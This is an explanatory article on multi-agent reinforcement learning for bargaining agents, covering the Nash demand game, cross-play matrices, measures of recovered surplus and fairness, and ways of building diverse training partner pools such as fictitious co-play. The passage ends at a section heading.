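# Training bargaining agents against diverse partner populations

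## Why separately trained bargainers fail to agree

Training against a diverse partner population is a method in multi-agent reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which several programs learn while interacting with one another. Two agents bargaining over how to divide something can both gain, but only if they agree. An agent trained with a single partner tends to learn a way of splitting that works with that partner but may fail with others. Training with many different partners is meant to help the agent reach good agreements with partners it has never met.

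A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action an agent might take next, based on what it has observed so far. Reinforcement learning adjusts a policy by trial and error, so that actions followed by high reward become more likely. A best response is the policy that earns an agent the most against a given partner. Policies form a Nash equilibrium if each is a best response to the others, so that no agent gains by changing its policy alone.

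The two fields often describe the same thing in different words, but Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, points out a case where their descriptions are not equivalent. An agent learning against a frozen partner has an ordinary single-agent problem, with the partner as part of the environment. If the partner is learning too, the environment keeps changing, because which actions earn a high reward depends on what the partner has learned so far. The strategies the two agents end up with can then depend on how their learning unfolded.

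### The Nash demand game

The simplest test of bargaining is the Nash demand game. Two players each name a share of a fixed sum without seeing the other's demand. If the demands fit within the sum, both players get what they asked for; otherwise both get nothing. The game goes back to *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953). According to the abstract of a 1950 version, Nash approached the theory of bargaining in two ways, by setting out axioms for a good solution and by modeling the negotiation process. The demand game takes the second approach.

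If two bargainers are dividing a sum of 10 and one demands 4, the other's best response is to demand 6. Demanding 5 would leave 1 unclaimed, and demanding 7 would earn nothing because the two demands would exceed the sum. Likewise, 4 is the best response to 6. More generally, the demands x and 10 − x are best responses to each other for any x between 0 and 10. *Indirect Dynamic Negotiation in the Nash Demand Game* (Guy, Homolová and Gaj, 2022) studies a repeated version in which demands are whole numbers from 1 up to one less than the sum. With a sum of 10, that version has nine exact splits, all of them equilibria.

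The general result is the same. Every efficient division is an equilibrium outcome, as Anbarci, Rong and Roy, in *Random-Settlement Arbitration and the Generalized Nash Solution*, note, and there is also a bad equilibrium in which both players demand the maximum and get nothing. Neither can do better alone, because the other has left nothing to claim. (The cap in the version of Guy and colleagues removes this one, since a partner who demands 9 still leaves 1.)

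*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) observes that theory alone does not predict which equilibrium players will reach in games with several. Nash addressed this by perturbing the game slightly so that only one equilibrium survives, which is the even split when two players value money alike. Players may also coordinate on a focal point, an equilibrium that stands out from the rest. The even split is the obvious candidate here too, but the players must share a sense of what stands out and a way of breaking ties.

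Simulations suggest that the even split is favoured but far from guaranteed. In a version with a resource of 10 and demands of 3, 5 or 7, described in *Methods, Models, and the Evolution of Moral Psychology* (2019), populations evolve towards the even split more often than towards the unequal ones. Arbitrary labels can change this, as in the model revisited in *Persistence of discrimination* (2017), where agents remember their opponents' past demands and carry tags that don't affect the payoffs. A norm can form between the two tagged groups in which one always demands the high share and the other always accepts the low one. Seat numbers can act as tags in a training run. If one policy always learns in seat 1 and another always learns in seat 2, an unequal split can develop based on that difference.

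Kamp and Fish (2024), in *Equal Merit Does Not Imply Equality*, show how strongly the outcome can depend on the starting point. Their game is a close relative of the demand game: one player offers a share while the other sets the lowest share it would accept, and the roles swap if the round fails. Both players use the same algorithm, which picks whatever strategy would have done best so far, with a penalty for moving away from a reference point. In a two-round version, Kamp and Fish kept the first proposer's starting strategy fixed and changed only the responder's. On a grid of 16 steps, one start leads to an equilibrium in which the responder gets a sixteenth of the surplus, and another start leads to fifteen sixteenths. (The surplus is what the players can gain together by agreeing, over what they get without agreement.)

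A bargaining convention is a settled way of splitting the surplus that works when both sides follow it. Agents can form one without explicit reasoning. In *Model-free conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning with heterogeneous preferences*, Köster, McKee and colleagues (2020) placed 24 agents in a grid world of coloured berries. Each agent earned 2 for a berry of its favourite colour and 1 for any other, and berries ripened faster when more of them shared a colour. The agents learned only from their own rewards, without planning ahead, but they still established common colours, sometimes working against their own favourite.

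### Two training runs, crossed

Suppose a developer trains a pair of policies on the demand game with a sum of 10. Run A ends with seat 1 demanding 6 and seat 2 demanding 4. Run B uses the same code with a different random seed and ends with the demands reversed. Both runs look like complete successes because each pair claims the whole 10.

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020) uses the term cross-play for play between agents that were trained separately, such as one policy from each run. In this example, self-play means play between the two policies that learned together.

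| Seat 1 | Seat 2 | Demands | Joint gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run A | Run A | 6 + 4 = 10 | 10 |
| Run B | Run B | 4 + 6 = 10 | 10 |
| Run A | Run B | 6 + 6 = 12 | 0 |
| Run B | Run A | 4 + 4 = 8 | 8 |

One crossed pair asks for more than the surplus of 10 and gets nothing. The other asks for less, so each player takes 4 and the remaining 2 are wasted. The average joint gain in cross-play is therefore 4, or 40% of the surplus, compared with 100% in self-play. Averaging over both seatings matters because testing only one would give either 0% or 80%. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues, 2026) defines the cross-play score of two pairs as this average.

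The loss in the example occurs whenever two runs settle on different splits. Let seat 1 demand a in one run and a smaller amount b in the other, with seat 2 taking the remainder each time. In one crossing, the demands exceed the surplus by a − b and the pair earns nothing. In the other, they fall short by a − b and the pair earns 10 − (a − b). The average is 5 − (a − b)/2, which is always below half the surplus. Bringing the two conventions closer together helps little, since runs that settle on 5.1 and 4.9 still average only 4.9 when crossed, and the pairs recover the whole surplus only when the conventions match exactly.

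"Self-play" can also mean an agent playing its own copy, and the result then depends heavily on whether the policy learned to play one seat or both. If the policy from seat 1 of run A always demands 6, it earns nothing against its copy. A single policy that observes its seat and has learned to demand 6 in one and 4 in the other will agree with its copy and divide the full amount.

Real deployments would pair agents from different developers, whereas most cross-play tests pair runs of the same code started from different random seeds. Wolski and colleagues checked whether this shortcut gives misleading results. They varied details of the code for one training method in Yokai, a purely cooperative game, and kept the 11 implementations that played competently. The average cross-play score was 4.89 between seeds of one implementation and 4.85 between implementations, so the shortcut held up.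 However, this evidence comes from one game without any conflict of interest, and all the implementations used the same training method, as if their developers had agreed on it beforehand.

### What giving way costs

Separately trained agents also fail to coordinate when their interests are identical. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) gives the example of robots that avoid collisions by swerving left or right. Each training run settles on a side at random, so robots from different runs crash half the time. The paper also describes a game with ten levers in which two agents get no reward unless they pull the same one. These conventions are arbitrary, and an agent loses nothing by switching to its partner's, provided both give the same reward.

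Bargaining adds a conflict over which convention to use. In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) distinguish pure coordination problems, where the players care equally about each of the best equilibria, from bargaining problems, where they prefer different ones. They also observed the resulting cross-play failures in trained agents.

In the crossed pair where both demand 6, either player could get a deal by dropping to 4. It would earn 4 instead of nothing, but 2 less than under its own convention, and would give the better share to a partner that refused to move. If both drop to 4, they again waste 2. A partner that always gives way is therefore good to have, but the best response to it is to demand 6, a problem the robots don't face.

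If every developer trained agents to demand half, the agents could agree on how to split a sum of money that both sides value equally. Stastny and colleagues give a small game in which it is much less clear what "half" would mean. The two players must choose the same one of two options, and a mismatch gives them nothing. One option gives them 4 and 1, which is the larger total, and the other gives them 2 each, which is better for the worse-off player. Choosing between the options with a fair coin that both players can see gives expected payoffs of 3 and 1.5, which have the largest product of the three. Each choice follows from a reasonable principle of fairness, so developers who choose different principles can produce agents that fail to agree with each other.

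General-purpose language models have their own tendencies in the demand game. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, ran 25 models through 38 games. In cross-play, their demands clustered between 32% and 51% of the sum, with Anthropic's models at 32% to 41% in the Nash demand games. Two players who each demand 41% leave 18% unclaimed, so models at the lower end lose surplus mainly through modest demands, although averages don't show how often a particular pair demands more than the whole sum. Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, where each player can gain by betraying a cooperative partner, ranged from 1.5% to 71.5% and did not predict how much a model would demand, so results from that game are weak evidence about bargaining.

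### Deal or No Deal

Much of the experimental work uses a richer game, Deal or No Deal (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017). Two agents see the same pool of five to seven books, hats and balls. Each agent has private values for the three item types, set so that the whole pool is worth 10 to it. Every item has value to at least one agent, and some have value to both.

The agents take turns sending free-text messages, in which they can make and answer offers, until one marks the negotiation as finished. Each agent then separately states who gets which items. Both score zero if their statements conflict or if they stop without a deal, which they may do after 10 turns. Experiments with current language models, such as *IB-RL* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026), keep the private values, the alternating messages and the zero score for failing to settle on a consistent division.

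The problem with "half" returns when agents have private values. Suppose two agents are dividing two hats, three balls and a book. The first values each hat at 5 and everything else at 0, while the second values each hat at 3 and each ball and the book at 1. If the first agent gets both hats and the second gets the rest, they score 10 and 4, a total of 14. If one of the hats goes to the second agent instead, they score 5 and 7, which totals only 12 but is better for the worse-off agent. Because neither agent can see the other's values, they can disagree about the division without knowing what the disagreement is about.

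Even people reached agreement in only 80.1% of the 5,808 human dialogues that Lewis and colleagues collected. Their own agents show how poorly success with a familiar partner can carry over. An agent that combined reinforcement learning with simulated look-ahead reached a deal in 94.4% of negotiations with a model that imitated human players, the kind it had trained against, but in only 57.2% of negotiations with people. A plain imitation model fell much less, from 87.9% to 76.5%. Mismatched conventions are probably only part of the explanation, since the optimised agent also bargained harder and people could walk away.

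A varied partner population might help in two ways. Suppose half of an agent's partners demand 6 in the demand game and half demand 4. With averaging, the agent uses one compromise policy for every partner. It always demands 4, which is compatible with either demand, and earns 4 each time. With partner inference, the agent works out which kind of partner it has, demands 4 from those who demand 6 and 6 from those who demand 4, and earns 5 on average. This requires evidence about the partner before the agent commits. Repeated rounds and the messages in Deal or No Deal provide such evidence, but a single round of the demand game does not. Both approaches would produce a deal every time, so counting agreements would not distinguish them.

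Does training with many partners teach agents to infer how their current partner bargains, or only to play a strategy that works better on average? How much of the surplus do these agents recover with partners held out of training?

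## Choosing the test and scoring the surplus recovered

The surplus an agent recovers with unfamiliar partners depends on which partners the researchers choose and what they count as a deal. Researchers who make these choices after seeing the results can unintentionally favour their own agent, so they should fix the test before training starts. They also have to save the test partners for the final evaluation. If a developer uses a held-out partner to decide which version of an agent to keep, the agent has in effect trained on that partner.

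Small differences in scoring rules can change which agent ranks first. In *Evaluating Language Model Agency through Negotiations*, Davidson, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) had six language models negotiate while keeping private notes of the offers they would accept. A "soft" agreement required the two sides' notes to match, and a "hard" agreement also required both sides to state a set phrase. When the models negotiated with copies of themselves, Claude 2 reached soft agreements most often (61%, against 46% for GPT-3.5), but GPT-3.5 reached hard agreements most often (40%, against 26% for Claude 2). Either rule is defensible, but choosing one after seeing the results would also determine which model ranks first.

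The same goes for rules about discarding failed training runs. In one game, Stastny and colleagues trained agents to maximise the total payoff and dropped those that learned a more equal outcome instead. Dropping them makes sense when comparing known fairness principles, but it also removes agents with accidental behaviour that a real developer might deploy without noticing.

Another early choice is how much the test partners should differ from the training partners. *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* trains sellers against two buyers, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4-mini, and tests them against two other buyers, including on car sales, which the training left out. But at least one of the test buyers, GPT-5.6-Terra, comes from the same developer as both training buyers and may bargain much as they do. Wang and colleagues are stricter, requiring that test partners share no parameters, prompts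 or reward rules with any system used in training.

### The cross-play matrix

Suppose researchers train a pair of policies in each of n separate runs. Let J(i, j) be the joint gain when the seat 1 policy from run i meets the seat 2 policy from run j. The cross-play matrix lists J(i, j) in row i and column j. The table below shows this matrix for the demand game with a sum of 10, using the earlier runs A and B and a run C that learned the even split.

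| | Seat 2 from A (demands 4) | Seat 2 from B (demands 6) | Seat 2 from C (demands 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seat 1 from A (demands 6) | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Seat 1 from B (demands 4) | 8 | 10 | 9 |
| Seat 1 from C (demands 5) | 9 | 0 | 10 |

The diagonal holds the self-play results and all other cells hold cross-play results. The usual summary consists of two means and the difference between them:

Self-play mean: SP = (1/n) × the sum of J(i, i) over all i

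Cross-play mean: XP = 1/(n(n − 1)) × the sum of J(i, j) over all i ≠ j

Gap: SP − XP

Here SP is 10, XP is 26/6 or about 4.33, and the gap is about 5.67. Run C has a reasonable convention but does hardly better than the others, averaging 4.5 in its four crossed pairings against 4.25 for A and B. In a purely cooperative game, J is the reward both players share, so one matrix is enough. In a bargaining game, researchers also need a matrix of each seat's own payoff, because the joint gain doesn't show how much each player got.

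The cross-play mean matters more than the gap, because agents can have a small gap and still do badly. Agents that always demand 1 would have no gap, but would recover only 20% of the surplus with each other. Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, rewarded agents for keeping their choices random during training, which made separate runs more alike. In the cooperative game Yokai, a reward large enough to bring every run to the same policy produced an extremely poor policy.

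The mean can also be far from every individual score. The six crossed cells in the table contain only 0, 8 and 9, but their mean is 4.33. Wolski and colleagues likewise found that cross-play scores in Yokai often cluster around several values, so researchers need enough seeds to see all the clusters. If training settles on one of two conventions with equal probability, three runs will all settle on the same one by luck a quarter of the time, and the researchers will see perfect cross-play. With eight runs, the probability is 1 in 128. Wolski and colleagues trained eight seeds per implementation, using up to nine hours of GPU time for each seed.

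Few of the numbers in a full matrix are independent. With eight runs, there are 56 crossed cells, and one odd run affects 14 of them. As Forkel and colleagues point out, the cross-play mean is still correct on average, but the usual formula for its standard error is wrong because it treats the cells as independent. This usually makes the result look more certain than it is. They propose training 2m runs, matching each with exactly one other, and computing the standard error from the m separate pairs.

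Wolski and colleagues adopted this rule. The benefit is an error bar that reflects the number of training runs. In one of their implementations, three of the eight seeds produced weak agents, so if every seed met every other, 18 of the 28 pairings would include a weak agent. They warn that this could make the whole implementation look bad, although matching seeds at random would include weak agents just as often on average.

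### Agreements, shares and recovered surplus

To measure surplus, researchers have to subtract what each side could get without a deal. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark adapted from business-school negotiation exercises, subtracts each side's best outside option from its payoff, adds the two results, and divides by the largest such sum any deal could give. Suppose the best deal has a total value of 10 and the two sides could get 3 and 1 elsewhere. A deal with a total value of 7 then recovers 3 of the available 6, or 50%, although its total value is 70% of the maximum. In Deal or No Deal, both outside options are zero, so the two percentages are the same.

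Papers on bargaining agents report several numbers that are easy to confuse:

- The agreement rate is the fraction of negotiations that end in a valid deal.
- Own utility given agreement is what the agent gets in the deals it reaches. Wang and colleagues divide this by what the agent would get if it took every item.
- Joint value given agreement is what both sides get in those deals, divided by the largest feasible total.
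- Recovered surplus is the agreement rate multiplied by joint value given agreement, which is the same as averaging over all negotiations with failures counted as zero.

An agent that reaches agreement 90% of the time with an average joint value of 0.85 recovers 0.765 of the surplus, while one that agrees 70% of the time with an average of 0.95 recovers 0.665. Scoring only completed deals would favor the second agent, even though it recovers less. An agent can even raise its average joint value over completed deals by failing more often, if it walks away from mediocre deals or fails mainly in the hard scenarios.

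This reversal occurred in the cross-play tests of Davidson and colleagues. In games with a single issue on which both sides wanted the same thing, GPT-4 had the highest payoff given agreement of the five models tested, at 0.87. It reached agreement only half the time, and its payoff over all games was the lowest, at 0.43. GPT-3.5 earned 0.80 when it agreed but did so 65% of the time, and it came first overall with 0.52. (These are each model's own payoffs, but the same arithmetic applies to joint gains.)

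The agreement rate can mislead too, because sometimes the right result is no deal, and an agent that accepts anything would still have a perfect agreement rate. Zhu and colleagues gave 232 language models a scenario in which no agreement could satisfy both sides, and only 149 walked away in all six attempts.

Own utility and recovered surplus measure different things. When two sides haggle over a price, any price between their limits recovers the whole surplus, and the choice of price only determines how they divide it. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports a trained buyer that takes 84% of the surplus in the deals it reaches. That figure shows how hard the buyer bargains, but an 84–16 split recovers the same total surplus as an even one.

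Recovering the full surplus is also a demanding standard. Zhu and colleagues report that 23 pairs of business students obtained an average of 87.4% of the largest possible surplus in a job-offer exercise with several issues.

### Scoring when the parties disagree about fairness

Adding up the two payoffs favours the utilitarian idea of fairness, on which the best outcome has the largest total. This is harmless in the demand game, where every exact split adds up to 10. It matters in the game from Stastny and colleagues, where the players can get either 4 and 1 or 2 each. A pair that settles on 2 each has a joint value of only 0.8, although neither player could do better without the other doing worse. The pair in Deal or No Deal that chose 5 and 7 over 10 and 4 would score 12/14, or 0.86. A reader who saw only the score might mistake the choice of a more equal deal for a failure to find a better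 one.

A welfare function gives each outcome a number for how good it is for the players together. This might be the total payoff, the payoff of the worse-off player, or the product of the two gains. Each has known drawbacks. For example, the total changes if one player's payoffs are in different units, and the product can leave a player worse off when the available payoffs improve. None of the four welfare functions that Stastny and colleagues compare has all five properties they list.

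Their solution is to score an outcome under several welfare functions and keep the best result:

Normalised score = the maximum over w in W of [w(outcome) − w(failure)] / [w(best) − w(failure)]

W is the set of welfare functions that the researchers accept as reasonable. For each w in W, w(best) is the highest value that any pair of policies could reach, and w(failure) is the value when the players fail to cooperate. The table applies the formula to the same game, with only two functions in W: the total payoff and the payoff of the worse-off player.

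| Outcome | Payoffs | Score by total | Score by worse-off player | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose the first option | 4 and 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both choose the second option | 2 and 2 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 |
| A shared fair coin decides | 3 and 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.9 |
| Mismatch | 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both settled conventions now score 1 and the mismatch scores 0. The coin scores 0.9, but it would score 1 if W also contained the product of the gains. Adding a welfare function to W can raise a score but never lower it, so researchers should fix W in advance along with the rest of the test. They should also decide whether to score each pair separately. If one pair gets 4 and 1 and another gets 2 and 2, each pair scores 1, but their average payoffs of 3 and 1.5 score 0.9.

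A further weakness of the normalised score for bargaining is that it gives the top score to an agent that always forces its favourite option on its partner, so each side's payoff has to appear next to it. Another option is to leave out the maximum and report several welfare functions side by side, as *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games* (2026) does with three. That replication also found that a model could do well in two negotiation games and poorly in a third, so a score from one game may not carry over to others.

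### How unfamiliar is the partner?

The easiest test with an unfamiliar partner uses one trained with the same code but a different random seed. A partner from another implementation of the same method should be a harder test, but Wolski and colleagues found almost no difference between the two in Yokai. They used Other-Play, which trains an agent with randomly relabelled versions of its partner so that conventions based on arbitrary labels earn little reward. They made 22 implementations by varying details such as neural network type, learning-rate schedule and starting weights, trained 176 policies in total, and discarded the 11 implementations that scored below a minimum in self-play.

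Their means were 4.89 within implementations (95% confidence interval 4.61 to 5.17) and 4.85 across them (4.75 to 4.94), so the experiment could have missed a difference of a few tenths.

A result for one algorithm in one cooperative game does not justify testing bargaining agents only across seeds. Other-Play is meant to remove arbitrary conventions, but relabelling can't reconcile two conventions that differ in who gets the larger share. Even in cooperative games, whether testing only across seeds is enough may depend on the algorithm. Forkel and colleagues trained agents without Other-Play in three such games, including Yokai, and found that the strength of the reward for randomness had a very large effect on cross-play, so two developers who set it differently could produce very different partners.

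A partner trained with another algorithm differs more from the partners an agent met in training. Language models from different companies are one example, and they also differ in training data. In the early test by Davidson and colleagues, soft agreement fell from 61% in self-play to 50% in cross-play for Claude 2, but rose from 19% to 43% for Google's chat-bison. Unlike policies trained as a pair, these models had not learned to negotiate with copies of themselves, so self-play gave them no special advantage.

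More recent tests use stronger models and control more carefully for who speaks first and who plays which role. Zhu and colleagues paired 13 models in every combination and found agreement rates between 78.9% and 96.5%. Swapping roles is essential here because their fitted model implies that one role in a price-haggling scenario gets about 62% of the surplus when both models are equally skilled. However, they rank models in cross-play by their share of the surplus. Since the two shares in a deal add up to 1, the ranking measures who claims more and is of little use for judging how much a pair recovers. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026) pairs three models over 720 games of four rounds each. In some conditions one agent loses its memory of the earlier rounds, so it is possible to check whether getting to know a partner helps.

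For bargaining, partners that follow a held-out convention are a harder test than partners trained with a new algorithm, which may arrive at a familiar split. Suppose an agent trains on repeated demand games with partners who demand 4, 5 or 6. An agent that always demands 4 will reach a deal with all of them but get nothing from a partner who demands 7, while an agent that works out what its partner wants could drop to 3. Researchers have to check that the held-out convention is different from those used in training. Stastny and colleagues compared partners that followed the same welfare function with partners that followed different ones, and cooperation generally suffered far more when the welfare functions differed. But in one game, nearly all the policies from one algorithm had learned similar, fairly equal outcomes. The researchers labelled the policies slightly closer to the largest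 total payoff as utilitarian, and pairing them with the others caused little additional failure.

People are the most demanding partners, as the sharp fall in agreement in the original Deal or No Deal experiments suggests. They can change their approach halfway through and may object to a split that a trained policy would accept. Tests with people are also small and depend on who takes part. Zhu and colleagues had students haggle with GPT-5 over the price of a property, and 92.1% of the 89 completed sessions ended in a deal. All the students came from one business school and had just taken a negotiation course, so other people might well have bargained differently.

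## Building the population of partners

An agent can learn to deal with many conventions only if its training partners follow many of them. The cheapest way to get varied partners is to run the same training code several times and keep the results. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, turned this idea into a method called fictitious co-play:

1. Train N agents separately. Each learns by playing with its own copy, and only the random seed differs between runs.
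2. Save a copy of each agent, called a checkpoint, at regular intervals.
3. Keep three checkpoints from each run: the untrained agent, one that earns about half the final reward, and the finished agent. Freeze them all, so that they stop learning.
4. Train one new agent against this pool, drawing a partner at random for each episode.

Step 4 trains the new agent to be a best response to the whole pool. It searches for the policy π with the highest average V(π, μ) over all partners μ in the pool, where V(π, μ) is the reward π earns with μ. The partners are frozen, so only the new agent adapts. Partners trained from different seeds follow different conventions. Earlier checkpoints add less skilled partners and need no extra training, because the training runs already produce them.

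### The cooking experiment

Strouse and colleagues tested the method in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks share a small kitchen, where they put tomatoes in a pot, wait for the soup to cook and deliver it. Both get the same reward for each delivery, so they have no conflict of interest. They can still block each other, for example if they walk in opposite directions around a ring-shaped kitchen.

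The pool contained 96 partners, made up of three checkpoints from each of 32 agents. The researchers compared fictitious co-play with three other training methods: self-play, a group of 32 agents learning together in random pairs, and training with a model that imitated recorded human play. Fictitious co-play led to more deliveries than the other methods with every group of held-out partners. Agents trained this way even beat the agent trained with a human model when the test partner was another human model.

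The researchers then changed the pool to see which parts mattered. The table gives average deliveries per episode.

| Test partner | Full pool | Finished agents only | Finished agents only, with varied neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model of human play | 10.6 | 4.7 | 7.0 |
| Held-out self-play agents | 11.2 | 6.9 | 8.6 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 | 3.2 |

Including the checkpoints made the largest difference. Varying the neural networks partly compensated when the checkpoints were left out, but added nothing when they were included. The number of seeds mattered less. Deliveries with the human model rose from 8.4 with 4 seeds to 10.6 with 32, and reached only 10.8 with 128.

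The researchers' later study with people is a cleaner test, because they had used the human model to choose the number of seeds. Each of 114 participants played 20 one-minute episodes with agents trained in different ways. Participants delivered the most soup with the fictitious co-play agents and preferred them to all others, although the preference over agents trained with a human model was only just statistically significant (p = 0.047).

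### Generated partners and varied kitchens

In *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) introduced GAMMA, a method that replaces the fixed list of partners with a generator. They recorded 100,000 games between members of a partner pool. One neural network learned to compress a recorded game into 16 numbers that describe a player's style, and another learned to predict the player's next action from those numbers and the game so far. Drawing 16 new numbers at random produces a new partner, whose style may fall between those of the original pool's members. The agent in training plays with a new partner in each episode.

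In a test with 80 people, using the generator raised the average score of fictitious co-play from 26 to 58 in one kitchen and from 34 to 65 in a more complex one. The original pool had only eight seeds. The generator helped less with pools whose members had been rewarded for differing from one another, and in one case the gain was not statistically significant (76 to 81, p = 0.64). The best scores, 91 and 93, came from a generator that learned from simulated partners and was then adjusted to a small set of human games.

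A generator can blend the strategies in its source pool, but it can't be relied on to invent one that is missing. The complex kitchen allowed both onion and tomato soup, but one of the source pools never used tomatoes. The partners generated from it didn't either, and the agent trained with them scored only 35. In bargaining, blending could also produce a partner with no usable convention. A blend of a partner that demands 4 and one that demands 6 might always demand 5, which would be usable, but it might instead switch between 4 and 6 at random.

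*Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (Jha, Carvalho and colleagues, 2025) varied the kitchen instead of the partner. The agent trained only with a copy of itself, but in kitchens drawn from as many as 1.16 × 10^17 possible layouts. Fictitious co-play agents scored zero across 100 new kitchens, mostly because each had trained in a single kitchen and the new layouts were unfamiliar.

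The tests with people are more informative, because they used two kitchens that the fictitious co-play agents had trained in and the cross-environment agents had not. The cross-environment agents still scored higher than the fictitious co-play agents, but lower than agents trained with E3T, a method that makes the training partner's actions partly random and teaches the agent to predict them. However, participants rated the cross-environment agents as better partners and collided with them less.

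The equivalent in bargaining is to vary the items and what they are worth to each side. Deal or No Deal already does this, but the optimised agent of Lewis and colleagues still did poorly with people. Varying the scenarios discourages arbitrary conventions, such as always giving the hats to seat 1, but agents from separate training runs could still learn different principles of fairness. An agent also loses little by getting out of its partner's way in a kitchen, whereas giving way in bargaining means accepting a smaller share.

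### From half-trained cooks to half-trained bargainers

Weak partners affect training differently in bargaining than in most of these kitchens, because a bargainer needs its partner's agreement to make a deal, while a good cook can make soup without help.

Suppose the demand game has a sum of 10 and whole-number demands, and an untrained partner is equally likely to demand anything from 1 to 9. An agent that demands d gets a deal with probability (10 − d)/9, so it earns d(10 − d)/9 on average. The best demand is 5, which earns 2.78, but 4 and 6 both earn 2.67. The agent therefore learns very little from this partner about what to demand.

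Untrained partners can do more harm when the players make alternating offers. If a partner accepts each offer with probability one half, whatever its terms, it will accept a 9–1 split within ten attempts 99.9% of the time. When delay doesn't reduce the payoffs, the best response to such a partner is to keep demanding nearly everything. A third of the pool in fictitious co-play is untrained, so the new agent would often practice this strategy.

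The half-trained checkpoints are also harder to interpret. If a finished agent earns 5 per game, a checkpoint that earns 2.5 might be a soft partner that always settles for 2.5, or a stubborn one that insists on 5 and fails to get a deal half the time.

A training run in *Multi-issue Bargaining with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, 2020) went through several such stages. One network made offers and another decided whether to accept them. At first, the second network accepted any offer that gave it something. After about 1,600 rounds of training, it began to let negotiations fail, both networks' rewards collapsed, and the first network then started to offer more. Checkpoints from this run would include a partner that accepts almost any offer, one that refuses to settle, and one that is fairly reasonable. This variety would be useful, but researchers would need to choose checkpoints by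 the offers they accept rather than by their reward.

Different seeds may also supply less variety than they do in cooking games, because every run might settle on the even split, as almost all runs did in one of Stastny and colleagues' games. If 90% of runs reach the even split, a pool of eight seeds will contain only even-split agents 43% of the time.

Rare conventions in the population can have little effect. Suppose 90% of partners demand 5 and 10% demand 6. In a single round, an agent that demands 5 earns 4.5 on average, while one that demands 4 earns 4, so the agent does best by demanding 5 and earning nothing from the partners who demand 6. Adding more seeds leaves these proportions about the same. If the researchers instead draw each convention equally often, demanding 5 earns only 2.5 on average, and demanding 4 is better.

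### Altered rewards and hand-written strategies

One way to get more varied bargainers is to give each partner a different reward during its own training. Suppose a partner dislikes getting less than the other side. If it receives x out of 10, where x is below 5, its reward is

x − α(10 − 2x)

α sets how much the partner dislikes getting less than the other side. If refusing a final offer gives both sides nothing, the partner does best to accept whenever this reward is at least zero, that is, when x is at least 10α/(1 + 2α). A partner with α = 0.5 accepts 2.5 or more, and one with α = 2 accepts only 4 or more. Drawing α at random therefore produces partners with different minimum shares.

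However large α is, the minimum a partner accepts never exceeds 5, so a pool built this way contains no partner that insists on more than half. Researchers who want such a partner have to use a different reward, such as one that penalises the partner for getting less than 7. Altered rewards are useful mainly because they make partners differ over the division itself, which is what bargainers disagree about. The main drawback is that each partner needs a separate training run.

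Hand-written partners need no training, and their authors can choose exactly what they insist on. A common type lowers its demands as the deadline approaches. In a simple version of the formula that Chang uses, the partner's target at round t of T is

u(t) = P_min + (P_max − P_min) × (1 − (t/T)^(1/c))

P_max is the partner's opening demand, P_min is the least it will accept, and c controls how quickly it concedes. Suppose a partner demands 100% at first and has a minimum of 40%. Halfway to the deadline, it demands 98% if c is 0.2, 70% if c is 1, and 48% if c is 5.

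Since this partner ignores what the other side does, an agent can exploit it by waiting. Chang calculates that if the partner's minimum is zero and the surplus is multiplied by d each round, the best time to accept is round −1/(c ln d), or the deadline if that comes first. With c = 1 and d = 0.9, this is between rounds 9 and 10. If the surplus doesn't shrink, the agent should wait until the last moment, and two agents that have both learned to do so can easily miss the deadline.

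Tit-for-tat partners match the other side's concessions. Chang trained an agent to bargain with two of them over three issues, worth 1, 2 and 3 to the agent and 3, 2 and 1 to its partner. The simpler partner considered only the size of the concessions, and the agent learned to make it give up the issue that the partner valued most, which wasted some of the surplus. The other partner also estimated what the agent valued and chose its offers accordingly. The agent's deals with this partner were worth about 4 to each side, the division with the largest product of gains. A small change to a hand-written partner can determine whether an agent learns to exploit it or to reach a fair deal.

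### Personas and models of human play

A developer can also prompt a language model to play a character, such as an impatient buyer or a landlord who won't go below a certain rent. This is quick, and the partner can argue in ordinary language. But a rude persona and a polite one may settle for the same share, especially since the language models Affonso tested made fairly similar demands. Stating a minimum share in the prompt is more useful than describing a manner, provided the developer checks that the model sticks to it. A pool of several different language models needs the same check.

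An agent that will bargain with people should train with partners that bargain like people, but self-play may never produce such partners. The best evidence comes from Diplomacy, a seven-player board game of conquest in which players can support each other's moves. In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained an agent without human data to play the version that bans communication. When six copies of it played with one agent based on human data, the human-based agent did extremely badly. But when one copy played with six human-based agents, it underperformed. These results suggest that the two types of agent had settled on incompatible ways of playing.

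Diplomacy is zero-sum overall, so the players have no joint surplus to recover. The experiment supports using human data to find conventions that self-play misses, but it doesn't measure how much this would help in bargaining.

Studies of the cooking game disagree about how much human data helps. In the 2021 experiment, fictitious co-play beat training with a human model. In Liang and colleagues' experiment, agents trained with a simple human model did better, scoring 54 and 85 in the two kitchens, compared with 26 and 34 for fictitious co-play. Liang and colleagues used a smaller pool of partners, which may explain part of the difference. Human data may also help more when there are many reasonable ways to play, since the human model's lead was larger in the kitchen with two recipes.

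A single model of human play adds only one partner to a pool, and it may miss much of the variety among people. Lewis and colleagues trained their agent against one such model. Several models, each based on a different group of negotiators, would be a better addition.

### Competition agents

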